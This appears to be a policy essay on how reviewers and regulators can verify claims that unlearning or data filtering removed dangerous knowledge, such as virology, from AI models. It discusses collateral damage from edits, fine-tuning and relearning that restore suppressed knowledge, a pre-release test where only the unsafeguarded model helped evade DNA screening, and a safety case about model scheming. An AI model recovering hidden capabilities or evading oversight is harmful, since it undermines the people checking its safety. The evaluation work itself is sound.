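Removing one ability can leave related abilities intact, but it can also damage abilities that nobody meant to touch, because features with overlapping directions change together. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, studied requests to make a model forget particular people, brands or concepts. They measured how similarly a model represents different items internally, then had it unlearn some items and checked the effect on others it had not been asked to forget.

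Items whose representations overlapped strongly with those of the items requested for removal lost 0.331 on average, on a scale where a fully correct answer scores 1. Unrelated items lost 0.082. When the researchers instead requested removal of the same number of randomly chosen items, the overlapping items lost only 0.052. The difference is large, but overlap may not explain all of it, because the model did not forget the two sets of requested items equally thoroughly. Anyone who tested only the requested items would have concluded every time that the removal had succeeded.

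Li, Zhu and colleagues present this overlap mainly as a security problem, since someone could use legitimate deletion requests to damage knowledge that a provider wants to keep. It also matters for removal claims because the overlapping items did not have to resemble the requested ones in any obvious way. A list of related abilities based on subject matter will therefore miss some of what an edit changes and include abilities that the edit does not affect.

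Overlap inside the network predicts where unlearning does damage. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured the distance between retained examples and the forget set in the model's representations, and found that unlearning did the most damage on the closest examples. A reviewer who has the weights can use these distances to choose additional abilities to test.

Ordinary benchmarks are poor at revealing this damage. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, wrote 100 harmless biology questions close in subject to the WMDP ones. They then tested Zephyr-7B before and after RMU:

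| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.9% | 31.7% |
| Harmless questions on neighbouring topics | 98% | 47% |
| School and college biology | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.7% | 57.6% |

The tested model lost 51 points on harmless questions about neighbouring topics and about one point on MMLU. A language model wrote the neighbouring-topic questions and no biologist checked them, but errors in those questions can't easily explain why the tested model stopped getting so many of them right.

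This is consistent with the finding that neighbouring topics suffer less than the target, once we allow for guessing. Zephyr kept about 16% of its margin over chance on the WMDP questions and 30% on the neighbouring ones, so performance on the neighbouring questions fell sharply, though less than on the target. One edit can therefore damage useful knowledge while leaving some of the related dangerous knowledge in place.

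### When damage to a neighbour is evidence of removal

A developer might point to such damage as a sign that the removal went deep. If the model has forgotten even vaccines, surely it has forgotten virology. Whether this is a good argument depends on how much a model would know about vaccines if it had never learned any virology. Suppose a developer has trained such a twin, with these invented scores:

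| Model | Virology | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 80% |
| Twin trained without virology | 30% | 74% |
| Edited | 31% | 55% |

The twin scores six points lower than the original on vaccines, presumably because some of what the original knew about vaccines came from virology papers. Removing virology should therefore lower the edited model's score by about six points. Its score fell by 25, so the other 19 points are damage and aren't evidence of whether the virology is gone.

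Suppose the edited model had kept its full 80% on vaccines. This should make a reviewer suspicious, though the developer would probably advertise it as precision. The model would still have knowledge about vaccines that the twin could not learn without virology papers. An unchanged score on a related ability can be evidence against removal if the twin's score shows that removal should have lowered it.

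The expected effect on other abilities can also be nearly zero. In the protein experiments, leaving out viral data changed non-viral loss by at most 0.008 nats. If editing the unfiltered model to forget viruses raised its non-viral loss by much more than that, the excess would be damage from the edit.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, compare the internal features of unlearned and retrained models, looking for features that only one of the two has. They used eight unlearning methods to remove 20% of the training images from an image classifier, then reused each model's features for a new task, telling flowers apart. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy and the original 89.7%. The unlearned models ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%, and those missing more of the retrained model's features tended to do worse.

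Retraining did not reduce performance on the new task, so the losses of up to 15 points were damage. But the method that did no damage was not much of a success either, because it lacked almost exactly as much of the retrained model's feature set as the original model did. This suggests that it barely changed the features.

The twin's score is hard to predict without training one. Dolgova and colleagues prove that a simple network, when retrained after an arbitrarily small part of the data is deleted, can learn a useful feature that the original never had. A twin could therefore score higher than the original on some neighbouring abilities.

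Where no twin exists, comparing removal methods gives a rough idea of which damage is avoidable. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight methods on the same target, and each produced a different pattern of damage. One of the methods produced nearly the same pattern on four families of language model. If losing the target made some other loss unavoidable, every method that removed the target would cause at least that loss. Damage that appears under one method but not under another equally effective one therefore probably comes from the method.

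### Why half an ability may be enough

Many edits degrade an ability without removing it, and halving a model's score may reduce the risk by much less than half when users can retry the task. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Success rate per try | Chance of a success in 10 tries | Chance of a success in 50 tries |
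|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | more than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |

Halving the success rate per try from 20% to 10% lowers the chance of at least one success in ten tries only from 89% to 65%. To halve that chance, the developer would have to cut the rate per try to below 6%. Even a cut from 20% to 5% achieves little against someone willing to make 50 tries.

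The calculation holds only if attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, so a reviewer should ask for success rates on individual tasks, measured over several attempts at each.

When every step of a long project must succeed, lowering a model's success rate per step lowers its chance of finishing by a larger proportion. For example, a model with an 80% success rate per step finishes a five-step project 33% of the time. If removal halves the rate to 40%, the model finishes only 1% of the time. But if the user can tell whether each step worked and can try each one up to three times, the success rate per step rises to 78% and the degraded model finishes 30% of the time, which undoes nearly all of the benefit of the removal.

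How useful a degraded model is depends heavily on the user's skill and tools. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask again, and may already have the knowledge that the model lacks. A search engine can supply missing facts, and a program that tests code can detect errors so that the model can try again. The same model might therefore be useless to a novice with a chat window and quite helpful to a specialist with software tools. A developer who claims that an ability is now too weak to matter has to specify which users and tools the claim covers.

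An ability that looks degraded may also be partly hidden. Scale, an AI company, worked with Princeton University and others to study Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model whose developers had left dangerous pathogens out of its training data. They report that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. Weak outputs from a filtered biological model therefore don't establish how much harmful ability its internal representations could support.

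### Testing related abilities by name

A model's failure on a target set supports a claim about related abilities only if someone has tested those abilities too. The developer should name them before seeing any results, because it is easy to dismiss an ability as unrelated once its result proves inconvenient. For a virology claim, the list might include other groups of viruses, new questions on the same topics, conclusions that follow from permitted biology, and the original tasks with documents supplied. It should also include useful related abilities, such as vaccine design, and any subject that overlaps with the target inside the network.

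Each ability needs its own margin for equivalence testing. For a dangerous ability, the margin limits how far the edited model may exceed the twin or some absolute level. The absolute level matters more where the twin can do the task, as in the protein models and in derivation from textbooks. For a useful related ability, the margin limits how much the model may lose, and it can usually be looser. *PreUnlearn* (2026) offers a simple layout for reporting losses, with separate figures for the forget set, for unseen text close to it, and for distant subjects. The figure for close text should be broken down by subject, since an average can hide differences between subjects, just as an average over all viruses can hide differences between viruses.

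The report should give the worst result alongside the average. One protein model had an average drop of 0.124 but a smallest drop of 0.010, and the smallest drop is more useful to someone worried about the least affected viruses. Worst results are noisy, however. If a model guesses on 20 separate tests of 200 four-option questions, its best score will typically be around 31% by luck. The report should therefore also give the number of abilities tested and a confidence interval for each.

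If a developer must pass every test, testing more abilities doesn't make it easier to pass by luck. When each test uses a 5% significance level, the chance of passing them all is at most 5% if even one ability lies outside its margin. But more tests do make it harder for a model that deserves to pass. With a 90% chance on each of 20 independent tests, it will pass them all only 12% of the time. The remedy is to ask more questions per ability, which costs money and encourages developers to keep the list short. A short list is acceptable if the claim is equally narrow.

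Publishing the full results could do harm, because an attacker would learn which dangerous subjects survived an edit and therefore where to start. The developer can publish the average score, the worst score and the number of abilities tested, and give the names of the abilities only to the reviewer.

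## What reviewers and regulators can require

No current regime appears to certify that a dangerous capability has been removed. The European Union's rules, the most detailed in force, require developers of the most advanced models to show that the risks are acceptable. A developer can cite removal as one reason they are acceptable, and must then provide much of the evidence that a removal certificate would need.

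### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers can demonstrate compliance by signing and following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta or DeepSeek. Providers who don't sign must show compliance another way.

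The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. Each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is over 400 times less than the threshold. Small open-weight models like these will usually fall outside the chapter, even if the evidence that they lack a dangerous capability is weak.

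The Future of Life Institute reproduces the official English text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter's signatories agree to choose safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model. Its open-ended list of examples includes filtering training data and training a model to refuse, but not unlearning.

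The chapter's glossary defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure their full likely range. Signatories' elicitation must at least match the skills of people who might misuse the model and the tools the model will have in expected use. Anyone can fine-tune published weights, so a developer who tests an open-weight model only with prompts has not met this standard.

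Evaluations must also have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting and free of methodological flaws. The glossary's examples include adequate sample sizes, controls for spurious correlations, and techniques that reduce a model's ability to evade oversight. External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A removal claim can meet two of these standards and fail the third. For example, a model might get the same low score every time on a large, carefully run exam, but that score could still be a poor guide to what a fine-tuned copy can do.

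In the chapter, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including those with limited or no safeguards. Evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider's report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited. A provider that reported only how often its product refuses virology questions would not meet this requirement.

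Providers must also bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially or operationally. The chapter gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. A provider that searches early and finds nobody qualified may proceed without outside evaluators but must account for the extra uncertainty.

The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, usually one whose risks the provider has already assessed as acceptable. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the provider must have no reasonable grounds to think it is riskier. This is a weak check on an edited model, because suppression alone can lower the dangerous-capability score. A relearning test might reveal such grounds, but a provider that never ran one might not have them. The chapter's reference model may also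 have learned plenty of virology, so it is not the kind that a removal claim needs.

The chapter has stronger requirements for when a conclusion must be revisited. Providers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's capabilities change materially, or if better evaluation methods undermine the original assessment. They must also generally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

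Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists its powers to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a provider to take measures to reduce risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the legal newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A recall would do little about open weights that people have already downloaded, so checking a removal claim is most useful before release.

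It is less clear who would do the checking. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says that the unit overseeing systemic-risk models is small and that the pool of independent experts who could evaluate these models is even smaller.

The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in early December 2026, describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so officials would have to decide whether to believe a developer who claimed to have removed a dangerous capability.

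### How much access each kind of evidence needs

A reviewer can run only the tests that the developer's terms of access allow. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make that more definite:

- *AL1*: evaluators can send queries and read the answers. They can also query earlier versions and a version without refusal training, and switch filters off. They get basic information, such as which topics the developer excluded from training.
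- *AL2*: evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to tokens.
- *AL3*: evaluators have full access to activations and gradients and can fine-tune with any training objective. They also get a detailed breakdown of the training data and of how the developer selected it.

Charnock and colleagues believe that these levels match the code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", but this is not an official reading. They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach. They also found that practice often fell short of even AL1. For example, some outside evaluators got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

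The proposal does not discuss removal claims. The following table applies its levels to the kinds of evidence such claims rely on.

| Evidence | What the reviewer must be able to do | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | Query the model as customers receive it | AL1 |
| Exam scores without safeguards | Query a version with refusals and filters off | AL1 |
| Relearning tests and recovery cost | Fine-tune the edited model and the original | AL2 |
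| Probes | Read activations | AL3 |
| Changes to the weights, and attacks that rewrite them | Inspect and alter the weights | AL3, with the weight files |
| Filter recall and training history | Query the training data and inspect the filtering process | AL3 |

Exam scores are the easiest evidence to obtain, which may be one reason removal claims so often rest on them. Fine-tuning, at AL2, is the most informative test that doesn't require access to the model's internals. None of the levels includes a model that never learned the subject, so a reviewer who wants one as a control would have to ask for it separately.

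Publishing the weights lets anyone run probes on the model and fine-tune it. Outsiders still lack the training data, the original model and time before release, so a reviewer of an open-weight model should negotiate for these.

Evaluators with deep access could leak a developer's trade secrets or details of how to defeat a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers let evaluators run tests through a controlled interface or on site, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. This arrangement suits relearning tests, because the evaluator needs to choose the training data and see the scores but doesn't need a copy of the model.

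### A model that refuses but still can

A recent test of an OpenAI model illustrates why reviewers need a version without safeguards. Before the model's release in November, the nonprofit SecureBio received several versions with the same weights but different safeguards, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

One test measured whether the model could help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request, while a version with no biological safeguards refused none and scored 69.8%. A reviewer with access only to the production versions would have seen no successes and could have mistaken a model that was very good at the task for one that couldn't do it.

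Turning off only some of the safeguards was misleading in a different way. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version refused just 2.1% of requests, although earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%. The refusal rate changed this much within a couple of weeks, although nobody had claimed to remove any knowledge.

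On a virology exam where experts averaged about 22%, the versions scored between roughly 59% and 62%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores so that refusals don't look like ignorance, but each version's score may then cover a different set of questions. A removal claim should come with the share of questions the model refused, its accuracy on the rest, and the score of a version that refuses nothing.

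SecureBio had the model for about 15 working days before delivering its final report, compared with the 20 in the EU code. That was enough time to find and retest a faulty safeguard. Testing a claim that a capability had been removed would also have required fine-tuning and comparison models, and probably more time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work much more closely with developers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, described pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

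In one of the first assignments, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six spent four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. None of these assignments concerned removed capabilities, but similar access would let a reviewer inspect training data and run relearning tests on site.

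These evaluators are limited in what they can publish. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers progress faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

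*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable when early publication would help attackers. SecureBio published its report two weeks after the model's release, by which time OpenAI had corrected the fault. A delay is harder to justify when the weights are about to become public and assessors have found that a removal claim is false.

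Some researchers told NPR that the pilots offer far less than the employee-level access OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around testing developers' safety claims. This suits removal well, because a precise removal claim is easier to falsify than a general assurance of safety. If the evaluator can't publish the evidence, readers should at least learn which tests it ran, which tests the developer did not allow, and whether the conclusion depends on anything redacted.

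### Safety cases and the inability argument

Even with good access, someone has to explain why the test results support the claim. Other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers update them from a system's early development until its retirement.

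A common format for safety cases separates claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as material that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. For example, the claim might be that a model lacks expert virology knowledge, and the evidence might be that it scored 30% on an exam. The argument would have to explain why a model with that knowledge would have scored higher.

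Developers most often use safety cases to argue inability, meaning that a model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries to or someone asks it to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such a case as an illustration, without claiming that it would be sufficient. The sketch breaks the main claim into capability limits and gives evidence that the model stays below each one.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute worked out a fuller version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer identifies ways in which the model could cause harm, derives test tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, defines the settings in which to run them, and connects the results back to the main claim. Applied to virology, this might look as follows:

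1. The model adds little to what a person with basic laboratory training could already do with a dangerous virus.
2. The most likely way it could add more is by answering expert questions that such a person could not.
3. A set of exam questions stands in for those expert questions.
4. Testers run the exam with safeguards off and with the tools and fine-tuning that such a person could use.
5. The model scores no better than one that never learned virology.

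The weakest step depends on the model's history. For a small, unedited model, the usual doubt is whether the exam covers the right knowledge. If a developer has used unlearning to remove a model's virology knowledge, a reviewer must also ask whether the edit only suppressed it. Reviewers can use the same template for both models, but the edited one needs extra evidence at the last two steps.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume a stable system with known ways of failing, but an AI model's risks can change after someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. Unlike a case for an aircraft part, which can remain valid until someone changes the part, a case for an open-weight model can fail because someone publishes a better attack.

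### What an outside review found

An external review of a published safety case shows how such arguments go wrong. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini didn't have both. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months and published their findings in April as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

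They found the top claim incomplete. It covered "internal deployment", but did not specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. It also left unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, and how long the conclusion would remain valid. Claims of removal often omit the same details.

"Severe harm" had no definition either, so the reviewers had to supply their own, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. In a removal claim, "expert knowledge" and "removed" are just as open to interpretation.

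Some steps in the case lacked a warrant, the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. For instance, the case assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It cited threat modelling and examples in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. A removal claim has an equivalent gap between a low exam score and the conclusion that the knowledge is gone.

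The reviewers also listed unresolved defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. They argued that severe harm doesn't always require stealth, citing a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 and a bad code release that lost Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Both events were accidents, and the Knight loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the Windows crash shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage. For unlearning, the obvious defeater is that fine-tuning on harmless text has restored supposedly removed knowledge. A developer should have to explain why this would not happen to its model.

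The review was also limited because the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, saw no unpublished supporting documents, and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case in a real decision or written it as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit for a public justification. A vaguer one would have given them less to criticise, so regulators should be careful not to treat a long list of objections as a sign of a worse argument.

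### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table and specimen certificate below are a synthesis of the evidence on removal, not existing law or an established standard. The table lists four claims a developer might make about virology. Each row assumes the developer has defined the ability, the model versions and the users in advance.

| Claim | Evidence required | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
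| "The model does not answer" | Refusal rates for the product as sold, on requests in varied styles and languages | A refusal rate below the stated level |
| "Users cannot prompt it to answer" | Independent prompt attacks, with a record of effort and signs that results have levelled off; ideally, limited fine-tuning as a harsher test | One prompt that reliably works |
| "The model does not hold the knowledge" | Scores without safeguards close to those of a model that never learned the subject; little recovery in relearning tests that succeed on a deliberately suppressed copy; training records if the developer filtered the data | Recovery after training that could not have taught the answers |
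| "It costs at least X to restore" | Failed attacks by skilled teams with budget X, using several methods, learning rates and rewritten weights, and an argument that covers untried methods | One successful attack that costs less than X |

A company with closed weights may need only the first two claims, but neither is evidence of removal. The last two are independent of each other, since a model with no knowledge of virology can still learn it with little training. Nobody has a general argument that covers untried attacks, so a reviewer can currently certify only that particular attacks failed within a given budget.

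This also means no reviewer could sign the virology claim drafted earlier, because it covered every fine-tuning method published within two years of release. The claim in the specimen is more modest and concerns an open-weight model pretrained on filtered data. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not hold expert virology knowledge. It scores below 35% on 2,000 unpublished four-option questions. |
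| Scope | The weights published on 1 March and two compressed versions; closed-book questions in English, Spanish and Chinese; users who can prompt or fine-tune the model but do not supply virology text |
| Training evidence | The filter caught 2,991 of 3,000 hazardous documents that experts had labelled. The developer applied it to all the data, including later fine-tuning. |
| Test evidence | With refusals trained away, the best version scored 31% (upper 95% limit: 33%). After fine-tuning on unrelated facts, it scored 32% (upper limit: 34%). |
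| Check on the tests | The same fine-tuning raised a smaller model, in which the developer had deliberately suppressed virology, from 30% to 50%. |
| Exclusions | Use with documents or web search; laboratory troubleshooting; other areas of biology; versions that other people have modified |
| Known recovery cost | The cheapest attack tried reached 60% after training on 900 million tokens of biology papers, for about $150 of computing. |
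| Access and redactions | AL3 for 30 working days; the developer redacted the names of filtered sources, and the reviewer saw them in full |
| Expiry | Six months after issue |
| Triggers for retesting | A new or newly compressed version; a published attack that raises the score above 35% without supplying virology; discovery of an unfiltered data source; a materially better test |

An expiry date on the certificate stops a developer from citing an old result after attack methods have improved, though it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The certificate should also include the recovery cost, even though it doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Without it, a reader could easily assume that a model with no virology knowledge is safe to publish, when somebody could add the knowledge for $150.

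The example relies on a model trained on filtered data because removing a capability after training is much harder to certify without an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data for comparison. A developer who had paid to train that comparison model at full size could simply release it instead.

### How strict the standard should be

One argument for strictness is that an open release is irreversible. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a removal claim delays the developer, who can come back with better evidence, but wrongly accepting a claim may leave the ability in circulation for good. Developers also choose many of the tests and want the release to go ahead. In addition, unlearning methods have repeatedly looked effective until someone tried a different kind of attack. The EU code recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment.

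A false certificate could do more harm than no certificate, because a company that believes its model has no virology knowledge may relax its filters or let more people fine-tune the model. Strict rules would encourage developers to filter data before training, which has a better record than editing the model afterwards.

Suppression can still be useful. In Che and colleagues' experiments, prompt attacks recovered much less from some unlearned models than tampering with the weights did. That resistance to prompts is a worthwhile safeguard for a company that keeps its weights secure. SecureBio argues that refusals built into a model are an important extra layer, because attackers may get past external filters or a company may switch those filters off for trusted customers. If regulators gave credit only for proven removal, developers might stop adding inexpensive safeguards that help in most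 cases.

Strict evidence is also expensive. Large companies can afford comparison models and weeks of outside testing, but a small developer with a less dangerous model may not be able to. The EU code is meant to allow for this by making the required scrutiny proportionate to the risk and simplifying some duties for smaller companies.

Most of this conflict disappears if regulators are strict about the wording of a claim instead of demanding the strongest claim from everyone. A developer could then get credit for showing that users can't prompt a model to answer, as long as it doesn't call this removal. Under a law like Schiff's, a regulator would still have to decide whether suppressing an ability is enough to allow release. For a model on a company's own servers, that the company monitors and can withdraw, suppression could often be enough. For published weights, I think the regulator should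 assume that someone will restore the ability and ask the developer to justify the release on that basis.
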